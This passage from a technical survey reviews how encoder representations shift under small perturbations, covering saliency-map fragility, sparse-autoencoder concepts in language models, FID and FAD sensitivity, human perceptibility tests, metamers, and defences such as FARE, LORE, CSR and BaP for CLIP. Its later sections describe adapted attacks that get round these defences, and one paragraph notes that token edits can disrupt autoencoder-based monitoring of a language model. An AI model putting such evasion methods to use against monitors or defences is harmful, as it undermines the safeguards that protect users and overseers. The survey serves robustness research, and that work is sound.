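For changes in brightness and contrast, the embedding was often least similar to the original at what Mansur and colleagues call the mildest setting, while AUROC kept falling up to the strongest one. Cosine similarity fell as low as 0.39 for the encoder CheXWorld and 0.41 for another, X-WIN. This seems to be a clear case in which a larger shift in the embedding did not mean more damage to the output.

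However, the "mildest" brightness setting may have been a large change. The test multiplied every pixel by 0.3, 0.6, 1.6 or 2.2. If the settings are listed from mildest to strongest, the first darkened the image by a factor of about 3.3, while the last brightened it by a factor of only 2.2. Darkening an image also keeps most of the contrast between tissues, while brightening it can turn pale areas pure white and erase their detail. The embedding may have responded mainly to overall brightness, and the head may have lost accuracy only when detail disappeared.

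The heads also had little accuracy to lose, since their AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.65 on unaltered images. For I-JEPA, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, the head reached 0.65, but a new linear classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.75, so the original head evidently wasn't using all the relevant information in them. AUROC is also computed over a whole set of images, so it doesn't show which images kept their diagnosis.

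### Explanations that change under a fixed label

An earlier experiment required the label to stay the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the score of the predicted class. Their search was to

maximise D(I(x + δ), I(x)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged label,

where I is the saliency map and D measures the difference between two maps.

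One study used 512 photographs that the image classifier SqueezeNet had labelled correctly. Changing pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 could move the area highlighted as important to the label from the main object to an irrelevant part of the picture. In one example, the map for a lorry highlighted a cloud above it. The label never changed, and the network's confidence hardly changed. Random changes of the same size were less effective, but still left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after.

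A saliency map can change this much because it usually depends on the slope of the score, not its height. Suppose the score for a single pixel value x is

S(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x).

The second term never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it makes the slope vary between −9 and 11. A tiny change in x can therefore reverse the pixel's apparent effect while leaving the score almost the same.

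Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the maps are accurate. Each one describes the network's sensitivity at its own image, and that sensitivity does differ between two nearly identical images. A saliency map is not the encoder's representation, so a change in the map doesn't show that the embedding moved far.

#### Concepts inside a language model

Sparse autoencoders provide a different kind of explanation, because researchers can name many of the components into which they split a language model's activations, such as "finance" or "sarcasm". If a is the vector of activations, the autoencoder computes

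z = s(Wa + b),

where W and b are learned and s sets all but the strong components to zero. The remaining components are the concepts that it reports for the text.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Li, Srinivas and colleagues changed or added a single token in short texts. They tested three language models, including Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, and used gradients to find the most disruptive token. When they replaced "Depot" in a headline containing "Office Depot" with "UITableView", a term from iPhone programming, only 23.8% of the strongest concepts stayed the same.

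Optimised edits typically left 20% to 30% of the strongest concepts in place, compared with 66% to 73% for ordinary synonyms. But in a separate test of a few concepts that the researchers selected, synonyms never switched any of them on or off, so ordinary edits probably damaged mainly weaker concepts.

Li and colleagues conclude that the edits did not substantially change the language model's own representations. The quantities they found to be stable were narrower than that:

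- **One property per dataset.** They trained a linear classifier on the activations to detect whether a text was a harmful request, business news, a positive review or about the arts. After the edits, it missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before.
- **The model's own summaries.** They read summaries that the model wrote of the original and edited texts. Some of the wording differed, but the summaries rarely reflected the inserted token.

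Neither test measures how far the activations moved. The activations must have moved whenever the concepts changed, because the autoencoder computes the concepts from the activations alone. A classifier that uses only one direction would not detect movement in the others.

Text edits are small but visible. Any reader would notice "UITableView" in a business headline, and it might be right for a programming concept to appear in response. The synonym test is fairer because it keeps the meaning nearly the same, although readers can still see the change.

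### How the main studies compare

None of the main studies meets every requirement.

| Study | Measure of movement | Output | Evidence about perception | Left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Distance, compared with the spread within a class | Label | Researchers' own inspection | Large movement under a fixed label |
| Kereliuk and colleagues | Accuracy of a second classifier | Label and confidence | Researchers found the changes audible | Distance moved |
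| Kim and colleagues | Whether the original stayed closest | Task performance | Thresholds from earlier work | Movement and output for each excerpt together |
| Song and colleagues | Share of tokens changed | Word errors | None from listeners | Tokens and transcripts of the same recordings |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cosine similarity and tokens changed | Word errors | Twenty listeners, who heard the noise | Optimised noise too quiet to hear |
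| Wani and colleagues | Distance, compared with unrelated images | Answer and margin | Added text is plainly visible | Optimised changes chosen to keep the answer |
| Mansur and colleagues | Cosine similarity | AUROC | Many changes are obvious | Which images kept their diagnosis |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Overlap of saliency maps | Fixed label, similar confidence | Limit on pixel changes | Movement of the embedding |
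| Li and colleagues | Overlap of concepts | One property of the text | Edits are visible | Distance the activations moved |

### When the representation is the result

Some systems have no head to absorb a displacement. Developers often judge an image generator by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the embeddings of generated images with those of real ones:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

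Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings of the two collections, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the embeddings vary around those averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The embeddings come from the classifier Inception-V3, and a lower score is better.

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, compared photographs of faces with JPEG copies of them. The copies scored about 21 at the default quality setting of a popular image library, while faces generated by StyleGAN2 scored about 3. Parmar and colleagues describe the copies as perceptually indistinguishable from the originals, based on a typical pixel error of at most about 3 of the 255 levels.

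An FID this high doesn't require any embedding to move far. If compression moved every embedding by the same vector of length 4.6, the FID would be 4.6², or about 21, even if the embeddings of different faces were usually much further apart than that. Because the FID compares averages, it is especially sensitive to small shifts that move all the embeddings in the same direction.

Resizing has a similar effect. When Parmar and colleagues shrank the same face photographs with two common programs, the FID between the two sets was 4.4. Only one program blurred the images before discarding pixels. Without the blur, fine details such as hair turned into false patterns. The FIDs of recent generators on these faces usually differed by less than 1, so the choice of program could easily determine which generator seemed best.

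Degrading the images could even improve the score. When Parmar and colleagues slightly compressed StyleGAN2's pictures of churches, the score improved from 4.00 to 3.48. The real photographs were JPEGs, and the generator had not fully learned to reproduce their compression artifacts.

The Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) uses the same formula with an audio encoder. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* tested six encoders on the same altered recordings. Raw distances varied widely between encoders, so the study divided each encoder's log(1 + FAD) values by the highest of them. A score of 1 therefore marks that encoder's strongest response to any of the changes.

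| Encoder | Noise, filtering and reverberation | Reversed or shuffled sound |
|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE, trained to reconstruct hidden parts of a spectrogram | 0.463 | 0.238 |
| EnCodec, trained to compress audio | 0.450 | 0.042 |
| VGGish, trained to classify sounds | 0.380 | 0.140 |
| Whisper, trained to transcribe speech | 0.147 | 0.495 |

A developer who uses EnCodec to evaluate an audio generator would hardly notice if the generator produced sounds in the wrong order. With Whisper, the developer would notice the wrong order but might miss added noise. VGGish responded nine times as strongly as Whisper to a pitch rise of one semitone (0.36 against 0.04), so an evaluation that uses VGGish could penalise a generator for harmless variation in pitch.

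Each score is relative to that encoder's own maximum, so Whisper's low score for noise could partly reflect its strong response to shuffling. The noise ranged from an SNR of 60 dB, which would usually be inaudible, to −5 dB, where it is louder than the original sound. The averages combine all these levels, and the study had no listening test. They are therefore better evidence of what each encoder ignores than of how it responds to imperceptible changes.

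### Whether a harmless displacement matters

In a system with one fixed head, movement in the representation does not seem to matter if the label and score stay the same. Every useful head discards some information, and a displacement in the head's null space does not change the output. A music tagger that gives the same tags with and without a faint hiss is working as intended.

A displacement that leaves one output unchanged may matter more when the encoder is shared, because another head may respond to it. In the music experiments by Kereliuk and colleagues, perturbations aimed at one network's output also reduced a second classifier's accuracy to chance, but the first network's output had changed too. The experiment by Li and colleagues is a closer match. The linear classifier and the sparse autoencoder both used the same activations, and the classifier's output stayed nearly the same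 while the concepts identified by the autoencoder mostly changed. This would affect someone using the autoencoder to monitor the language model, but not someone using the classifier.

This reply doesn't make every large displacement important. A head has to respond to the direction of the movement, and the distance reveals little about that. In *Probing Spatial Structure in Pretrained Audio Representations*, some of the most informative embeddings moved less than weaker ones. The study adjusted each cosine similarity s for the average similarity μ between unrelated recordings:

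displacement = 1 − (s − μ)/(1 − μ).

The displacement is 0 if the embedding points in the same direction as before and 1 if it is only as similar to the original as an unrelated recording's embedding would be. For example, a similarity of 0.9 gives a displacement of 0.25 if unrelated recordings have an average similarity of 0.6 to the original, and a displacement of 1 if their average is 0.9.

An embedding can be informative without moving far, as long as it moves consistently. For example, a linear head can learn to predict a room's size from an embedding that always moves by 0.1 in the same direction when the room gets larger, but it may learn nothing from one that moves by 10 in a different direction for every recording.

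The study changed the actual sound source or room, which an encoder can reasonably represent, so a large displacement was not necessarily a fault. To find out whether an imperceptible change matters, developers could train several heads on clean embeddings, such as ones that recognise words, speakers and emotions, then test them all on the same altered recordings. A displacement that affects none of these heads could still affect a future one, but unless developers have a specific use in mind, they have little reason to treat it as a defect.

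## Comparisons with human hearing and vision

Anyone with a model's weights can check whether a change δ moved the representation of an input x by comparing φ(x + δ) with φ(x). Checking whether the change is imperceptible requires an experiment with people. Most studies instead cap the size of δ and assume that people would not notice a change that small.

Whether a person notices a change to an image or sound x depends on the change's pattern as well as its size. Let u be a pattern with norm 1, and let T(u) be the smallest α at which someone can reliably tell x + αu from x. Limiting a change δ to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε guarantees that nobody will notice it only if ε is below T(u) for every u.

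### What people see at a fixed limit

Studies of whether people notice perturbations of up to 8 of the 255 levels reached different conclusions. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people noticed such changes too easily for them to count as successful attacks. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw photographs of faces next to their perturbed copies and tried to pick the perturbed one, with "both the same" as a third option. They were right 60.8% of the time at 8 levels and did no better than chance at 4.

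*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) mixed perturbed images with clean ones and asked people to label each as perturbed or clean. They correctly identified 27.4% of the perturbed images at 8 levels and 42% at 16. Faint noise is harder to spot without the original alongside, which may explain part of the difference from the test with faces.

How visible the changes are also depends on the attack, even when the limit and the task are the same. In another test in that study, ten participants saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a limit of 16 levels. They had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed, and they chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these percentages measure only how visible the attacks were relative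 to each other and are not detection rates.

### A listening test for altered music

Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, tested how well common audio measures match listeners' judgments. They made 18,000 altered versions of ten-second clips, using six kinds of change with randomly chosen settings:

- Gaussian noise, with a limit between 1% and 100% of the music's average amplitude
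- uniform noise, with a limit between 0.1% and 1% of the peak amplitude
- noise in a single frequency band
- pitch shifts of up to five semitones
- speed changes of up to 20%
- dynamic range compression, which reduces the difference between loud and quiet passages.

The 200 volunteers, 50 of them with musical backgrounds, used their own headphones and rated how similar each version sounded to its original. In a separate test of 45,000 trials, they heard two altered versions of the same clip and chose the one closer to the original. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with these choices.

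| Measure | Correlation with listeners |
|---|---|
| SNR | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q, a model of human hearing | 0.31 |
| Difference between spectra | 0.32 |
| Fréchet distance, VGGish embeddings | 0.33 |
| Fréchet distance, MERT embeddings | 0.44 |
| MERT with a simple trained network | 0.55 |
| Perceptually-Aligned MERT Transformer (PAMT) | 0.65 |

SNR did poorly partly because the mix included changes in pitch and speed, which SNR isn't suited to measuring. It might do much better at ranking several levels of the same noise.

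The researchers built PAMT by training a small network on the output of MERT, an existing music encoder whose weights they left unchanged. The training moved the embeddings of a clip and its altered copy closer together and pushed them away from the embeddings of other clips. The small network also received information about the alteration, such as its type and strength.

That description may account for some of PAMT's lead. The fact that a clip is five semitones higher is a good clue to how different it will sound, and the other measures didn't include that information. Liu and colleagues don't explain what description PAMT receives when it compares clips in the test. The test also used the same six kinds of change as the training, so the correlation could be lower for other kinds of change.

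Although Liu and colleagues call the changes adversarial, they didn't optimise them against any model, and listeners would easily hear many of them. They report that PAMT separates noticeable changes from imperceptible ones well. But the study measured how similar clips sounded by having people choose the closer of two versions, which doesn't show whether they could detect a difference in either one.

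### Thresholds along a network's own directions

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, measured detection thresholds for image changes computed from a network. They treated the representation as φ(x) plus random noise, because responses in the brain also vary from one viewing to the next. The Fisher information matrix then describes how easily an ideal observer could detect each small change from the noisy representation:

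F = JᵀJ,

where J is the encoder's Jacobian. The eigenvectors of F are the singular vectors of J. Along a direction with singular value σ, the predicted threshold is proportional to 1/σ. If the largest singular value is 50 and the smallest is 0.5, the least noticeable change should have to be 100 times as strong as the most noticeable one before anyone sees it.

These two extreme directions are called eigen-distortions. To find the most noticeable one, the researchers started with random noise, multiplied it by F, scaled it back to length 1 and repeated. To find the least noticeable one, they subtracted the largest eigenvalue from each diagonal entry of F and ran the same procedure on the resulting matrix. PGD finds roughly the most noticeable direction when the limit is on Euclidean length.

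They then tested both distortions on people, using six photographs. In each trial, a participant saw the original and a distorted copy for one second each, in random order, and said which looked more distorted. The strength of the distortion changed from trial to trial. After 120 trials, the threshold was the strength at which the participant would be right 75% of the time. Each network layer received the score

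D = average of ln(T_least / T_most),

where T_least and T_most are the human thresholds for the two distortions. If people need 20 times as much of the least noticeable distortion, D is about 3. If they find both equally easy to see, D is 0 and the layer has predicted nothing about human vision.

Early layers of the image classifier VGG16 predicted the detection thresholds of ten participants better than deep layers did. The distortions predicted to be most noticeable were easier for people to see when they came from deeper layers, but so were the distortions predicted to be least noticeable. The deep layers hardly responded to patterns that people could see quite well.

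Berardino and colleagues also trained several models to predict people's ratings of distorted images. Three of them did about equally well on images not used for training. A four-layer network with 436,908 parameters had a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings, a version of VGG16 had 0.84, and a model of early visual processing with only 12 parameters had 0.82. But in the threshold test, which had 19 participants, the 12-parameter model did far better than the other two. Those two also did somewhat worse than the early layers of the original VGG16.

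The 12-parameter model includes local gain control, which divides each response by the average brightness or contrast nearby. It therefore responds less to a faint pattern on gravel than to the same pattern on a plain wall, as people do. The result also shows that a model can match people's ratings of a fixed set of changes and still fail on changes computed from the model itself. This could also be true of PAMT, which Liu and colleagues compared with listeners only on changes with random settings.

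D depends only on a ratio, so multiplying every output of the encoder by 1,000 would not change it. A high D therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that an invisible change moves the representation a long way. To test for this, researchers could set the most noticeable distortion just below the human threshold and compare the displacement it causes with the usual distance between the representations of unrelated images.

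Several later studies build on this method:

- Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, looked for the two distortions whose relative visibility differs most between several models. Random distortions hardly distinguished four models of early vision, while the chosen pair separated them clearly. The researchers compared the models with human vision by looking at the images themselves, without measuring thresholds.
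- *JLD* (2026) uses an encoder's Jacobian to define a distance between images. Changes with equal pixel error differed in this distance by a factor of up to 4.4. The distance was also less sensitive in textured areas, where people are worse at noticing faint patterns.
- Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, found nearly the opposite pattern to the one in VGG16. Eight participants were less sensitive to changes based on a network's first layer than to changes based on later ones, which the researchers interpret as poorer agreement at the first layer.

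The results for VGG16 don't necessarily conflict with those of Kamao and colleagues, who used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, changed texture statistics that vary across many photographs, and showed the images away from the centre of gaze. But early layers evidently don't match human vision better than later layers in every network and test.

### Different inputs with the same representation

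Searching for small changes that move a representation cannot uncover the reverse fault, a large change that hardly moves it. Metamers can. In the study of colour vision, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same to people. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made metamers for neural networks by starting from noise and solving

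minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖² over x′,

where x is a natural image or recording and φ is the network up to a chosen layer. Nothing keeps x′ close to x. If the representations match at one layer, they also match at every later layer, so the network gives x′ the same label as x.

The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its representation matched the original's much better than the representations in random pairs matched each other. Participants then tried to recognise the metamers, choosing from 16 categories for images and from a list of 587 words for speech.

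People could recognise metamers from the early layers of the three image networks, but not from the deepest layers of any of them. Metamers from an audio network trained to recognise words also became unrecognisable with depth. Changing that network's design to reduce aliasing (false patterns that appear when a layer discards samples without smoothing first) made its metamers easier to recognise, although those from the deepest layers were still unrecognisable.

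Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed recognisable photographs from deep layers, but their method favoured natural-looking images. Feather and colleagues left out this kind of bias because it can hide how much information a representation has lost.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with many more networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Human recognition of metamers fell to near chance for those from the last stages of ten image networks, and metamers from late stages of two speech networks sounded like noise. Four image networks trained without labels had the same problem, so training with labels is not the cause.

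Other networks usually failed to recognise these late-stage metamers too, so each network seems to have learned to ignore additional differences of its own. If recognising objects required ignoring these differences, all good networks should ignore roughly the same ones.

#### Two separate faults

An encoder can be too sensitive in some directions and too insensitive in others. Suppose a person notices a change of 1 or more in either of two inputs, and the encoder is

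φ(x₁, x₂) = (100x₁, x₂/100).

The representation moves by 50 when x₁ changes by 0.5, which is imperceptible, but by only 0.5 when x₂ changes by 50, which is obvious. Replacing 100x₁ with x₁ would fix the excess sensitivity to x₁, but the representation would still respond too little to x₂.

The metamer experiments provide evidence that the faults are separate in real networks. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable for image networks and for most of the speech networks, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. But among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the more robust ones did not have reliably more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31).

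One modified version of AlexNet reduced aliasing. Another began with filters modelled on the visual cortex and added noise to their outputs during training. The two were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations, and both were more robust to feature adversaries than the original AlexNet, but people recognised the first network's metamers much more often than the second's.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) examines a version of this fault in which a large perturbation leaves the predicted label unchanged. It lists as an open question whether robustness to small perturbations also protects against these large ones. The metamer results suggest that any such protection would be incomplete.

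An encoder that copied its input would pass the metamer test, because its only metamers would be the original inputs, but it could be of little use for recognition. Passing the test also does not show how far a faint hiss moves the representation.

### Auditory networks with random responses

An ordinary encoder gives exactly the same output each time it receives the same input, so even a tiny difference in output distinguishes two inputs. Nerve cells respond a little differently each time, which limits what an animal can detect. If a single response varies with a standard deviation of 1 and a change to the input shifts its average by 0.2, even an ideal observer who saw one response would correctly identify which input caused it only 54% of the time. With a shift of 3, the observer would be right 93% of the time.

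In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) built this kind of variation into a network that recognises 793 spoken words. The network first converts sound into a cochleagram, a kind of spectrogram modelled on the inner ear. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the cochleagram before passing it to the remaining layers.

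More noise made the network more robust to optimised perturbations up to a point, beyond which robustness fell. At its best, the noisy network was only slightly less accurate under attack than an adversarially trained one. Noise can also make an attack fail by disrupting its gradients, so the researchers averaged eight gradients at each step. Training with noise helped even when they switched the noise off for the test, so disrupted gradients can't be the whole explanation.

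To see why the noise helped, they collected thousands of noisy cochleagrams for each of ten sounds and trained a linear classifier to separate the clean versions from the perturbed ones. The weaker the perturbation, the more the two groups overlapped. If a perturbed sound produces a cochleagram that the clean sound could also have produced, later layers can't reliably separate the two. But noise can also make different words overlap, which is probably why too much of it was harmful.

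The size of a displacement can be misleading unless we compare it with the normal variation in the responses. In similar image networks, small perturbations still spread the representations out, whereas adversarial training kept them close together. The noisy networks were more robust than ordinary ones because the displacement stayed within the range of their responses to the clean image.

This makes the network's responses more like those of a biological sensory system, but Dapello and colleagues did not test any listeners. They acknowledge that people can often hear such audio perturbations when they are strong enough to change a network's answer.

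### Perturbations that influence people

Some perturbations designed for networks also slightly affect people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two perturbed copies of the same photograph. In one experiment, one copy was perturbed to make a group of networks more likely to classify it as, for example, an elephant, and the other to make them more likely to classify it as a clock. The original photograph showed neither. Participants had no time limit to choose the copy that looked more like an elephant or, in other trials, more like a clock.

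With changes of at most 2 levels, 52% of the 389 participants' choices were for the copy that the networks would favour, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the perturbations. The human effect was tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. General distortion can't explain it, because participants chose differently between the same two copies depending on the question.

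The perturbations did not make people misidentify the photographs. Even at 16 levels, participants made few mistakes when classifying single images. They tended to prefer perturbations from a self-attention network to those from a convolutional one. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely, which may have made them more meaningful to people.

Earlier evidence for shared sensitivity was weaker. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported that people could often guess which label a network would give an adversarial image, but many of the images were synthetic patterns or had obvious changes. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and the labels people could choose from. Veerabadran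 and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using natural photographs with much smaller changes.

In *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, Guan and Valiant (2019) raised the share of words that people misheard from 10.0% to 24.8% by pairing the sound with video of different lip movements. They point out that this isn't the human equivalent of an adversarial example, because a mismatched video is not a slight change to an ordinary input.

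The 52% result suggests that the word "imperceptible" can be misleading. By the usual convention, a change is below threshold if people detect it less than about 75% of the time, but such a change can still influence their choices. It would be safer to say that people cannot reliably detect the change than that it has no effect on them.

### Which studies have earned the word "imperceptible"

The strongest case in audio is still the experiment by Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues, who weakened only inaudible frequencies. However, the change was an ordinary one, and they measured its effect only on genre labels.

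The best evidence on optimised changes to images comes from the side-by-side test with faces, in which volunteers performed at chance when the changes were limited to 4 levels. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of models that predict brain activity, also checked its perturbation size in a small pilot experiment and found it below the detection threshold. Both results apply only to images and viewing conditions similar to those tested.

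A result at chance also doesn't rule out a weak effect. In a two-choice test, a true rate of 52% is two standard errors from 50% only after about 2,500 independent trials. The test with faces had 780 judgments at each limit, all from the same 26 people.

No study of optimised perturbations in music or speech covered so far has shown that its changes are imperceptible. Kereliuk and colleagues called their own changes perceptible, and listeners noticed those of Zhang and colleagues and of *MAIA*. Prinz and colleagues came closer, but they relied on their own listening. "Quiet" or "hard to notice" would describe these changes more accurately than "imperceptible".

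## Experiments that try to make encoders stable

Song and colleagues roughly halved their tokenizer's token changes by adding only a training penalty, so the instability must have come partly from the original training objective. Other fixes can also help identify causes of instability if the versions compared differ in only one respect.

The result also depends on the attack used in the test. A perturbation computed from the original encoder may fail on the repaired one just because the sensitive directions have moved. In an adapted attack, the attacker instead computes the perturbation from the repaired system, with knowledge of the repair.

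### Adversarial training and feature adversaries

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, searched for feature adversaries in two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. They used essentially the same search as Sabour and colleagues, which moves a source image's representation towards that of an unrelated target, and tried a range of limits r on the length of δ. They computed each perturbation from the network under test, so the attack was adapted.

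The ordinary network was easy to manipulate, like those in the earlier experiments. In the adversarially trained network, the source's representation stayed far from the target's until r was much larger than the perturbations used in training. With no limit on the perturbation, the search produced images that people would recognise as similar to the target, which fits the later finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable.

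Sabour and colleagues had found that even untrained networks have feature adversaries. The two results suggest that networks start out with this weakness but that training can remove much of it. However, Engstrom and colleagues measured a representation's distance to a target, not its distance from the source, and a representation can stay far from one target while moving a long way in another direction.

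### Retraining CLIP without moving its clean embeddings

Many systems depend on CLIP's existing embeddings, so a repair that moves the embeddings of clean images could break those systems. Two methods try to make CLIP robust with brief extra training.

TeCoA, a training method that Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses labeled photographs to make CLIP more stable. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a dog". For each training photograph, TeCoA finds a small perturbation that makes the correct phrase score badly, then adjusts the encoder so that the phrase scores well despite the perturbation.

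Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two problems with this training. It uses only the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it can distort an embedding's relationship to any other text. It also relies on cosine similarity, so it doesn't penalize changes to an embedding's length. A system such as LLaVA, which answers questions about images, uses both length and direction.

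Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or text. Its loss for an image x is

L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder and φ is the copy in training. The training repeats these steps:

1. Compute φ₀(x), the original encoder's embedding of the clean image.
2. Run ten steps of PGD to find the perturbation that takes φ(x + δ) furthest from φ₀(x).
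3. Adjust the weights of φ to bring φ(x + δ) back towards φ₀(x).

The second step is the usual search for the worst small change, except that the reference point comes from the original encoder. Since δ = 0 is a permitted perturbation, the loss is at least ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖², so a low loss also keeps the clean embedding near its old position. The procedure takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

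Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that an embedding that stays close keeps its similarity to every text. For any text embedding t,

|cos(φ(x), t) − cos(φ₀(x), t)| ≤ 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖.

If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. The inequality holds for any two vectors, so it also applies with φ(x + δ) in place of φ(x). But PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee that the distance is small for every δ.

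They then replaced the encoder in LLaVA and changed nothing else. The table gives scores for captions of photographs from the COCO collection. The researchers adapted the attacks to each encoder by optimising them against LLaVA with that encoder in place.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attack, 2 levels | Attack, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2 levels | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 |
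| FARE, trained at 2 levels | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4 levels | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4 levels | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

Every row used the same architecture, so CLIP's extreme sensitivity depends on its weights. FARE is still far from stable. Even when trained against 4-level attacks, it lost 60% of its clean score under one. It also didn't beat TeCoA on every test. On a set of questions about images, TeCoA scored slightly higher under the 4-level attack (31.7 against 30.5) but lower on clean images (63.2 against 68.3).

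Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found in *LORE* that when FARE allowed perturbations as large as 8 or 10 levels, accuracy on clean images fell sharply and fluctuated early in training. This may be because the perturbed embeddings start so far from the clean ones that pulling them back also moves the clean ones out of place.

LORE minimises the same loss, but with a separate limit on how far clean embeddings may move:

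‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖φ₀(x)‖².

A small extra network sets a penalty for each image and learns to raise it where the encoder breaks the limit. This gave higher accuracy under attack than adding one fixed penalty to FARE, with the same or better clean accuracy. Raising ρ made the encoder more robust but less accurate on clean images.

The limit also implies that no cosine similarity changes by more than 2√ρ. This guarantee is weak in practice because it allows a change of 0.63 at ρ = 0.1, a value that Khodabandeh and colleagues used in one experiment. The exact geometric maximum at this ρ is about 0.32, but even that could easily change which caption fits best, so the case for LORE rests on its measured accuracy.

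### Correcting images before CLIP classifies them

Test-time defences correct suspicious images as they arrive instead of retraining the encoder. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tested which parts of an image CLIP is most sensitive to. Perturbations restricted to broad, smooth patterns needed a limit of 16 levels to do as much damage as fine patterns did at a limit of 2. Blurring an attacked image also moved its embedding much further than blurring a clean image or one with random noise did.

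Their defence, CSR, uses this difference. It blurs each image slightly and compares the embeddings before and after. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, CSR leaves the image unchanged. Otherwise, it takes three gradient steps to find a correction of at most 4 levels that moves the embedding towards the blurred image's embedding and away from its starting point.

Across 16 datasets, CSR raised CLIP's average accuracy under a 1-level attack from 1.0% to 58.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 62.9%. In the same comparison, clean accuracy was 50.1% for FARE and 43.6% for TeCoA.

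These results probably overstate the protection. With a stronger attack at 4 levels, CSR's accuracy on two datasets of scenes was 43.8%, higher than its 39.8% on clean images. Nie and colleagues suggest that the perturbations reveal the direction of the correct label. An attack pushes an image away from that label, so CSR can recover the label by pushing the image the other way. An attacker who knew about CSR would have good reason to avoid revealing this direction.

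*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar defence, BaP, which edits one layer of CLIP so that the typical shift caused by an attack produces a strong signal there. BaP corrects only the images that set off this signal. The table compares ImageNet accuracy, in percent, under three kinds of PGD attack at four levels.

| Defence | Clean images | Attack on the match with the correct text | Attack towards a wrong label | Attack on the embedding alone |
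|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FARE | 48.0 | 46.2 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| CSR | 62.5 | 60.3 | 46.9 | 49.7 |
| BaP | 60.3 | 34.6 | 36.1 | 42.4 |

The last column is the most relevant because that attack maximises displacement without using a label. Under this attack, CSR's lead over FARE shrinks from 14 percentage points to 3.

FARE lost less than two points in every column, although adapted attacks of the same size reduced its caption score in LLaVA by 60%. The perturbations in this comparison may therefore have been generated using ordinary CLIP instead of the defended versions. The main tests of CSR do not include an attack designed to defeat it.

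Wang and colleagues tested BaP with an adapted attack designed to cause errors while keeping the signal below the detection threshold. At one level, it reduced BaP's accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2%. The attack accounted for detection but not for the correction that follows, so an attack that accounted for both might reduce accuracy further.

CSR also relies on the attack using fine detail. When an attacker instead shifted the colours of the whole image, CSR's accuracy was 3.7%, hardly better than the 2.2% for CLIP without a defence.

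### Tokenizers that take a vote

Song and colleagues built StableToken, a tokenizer designed to keep small displacements from flipping bits. Five separate linear layers, or voters, each compute 13 numbers from the encoder's output. The signs of these numbers are the voter's 13 bits, and each bit of the final token takes the majority value across the five voters.

In the earlier example, each bit flipped with probability 2%, which changed about 23% of tokens. With five independent voters, a bit is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong:

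10(0.02)³(0.98)² + 5(0.02)⁴(0.98) + (0.02)⁵ ≈ 0.00008.

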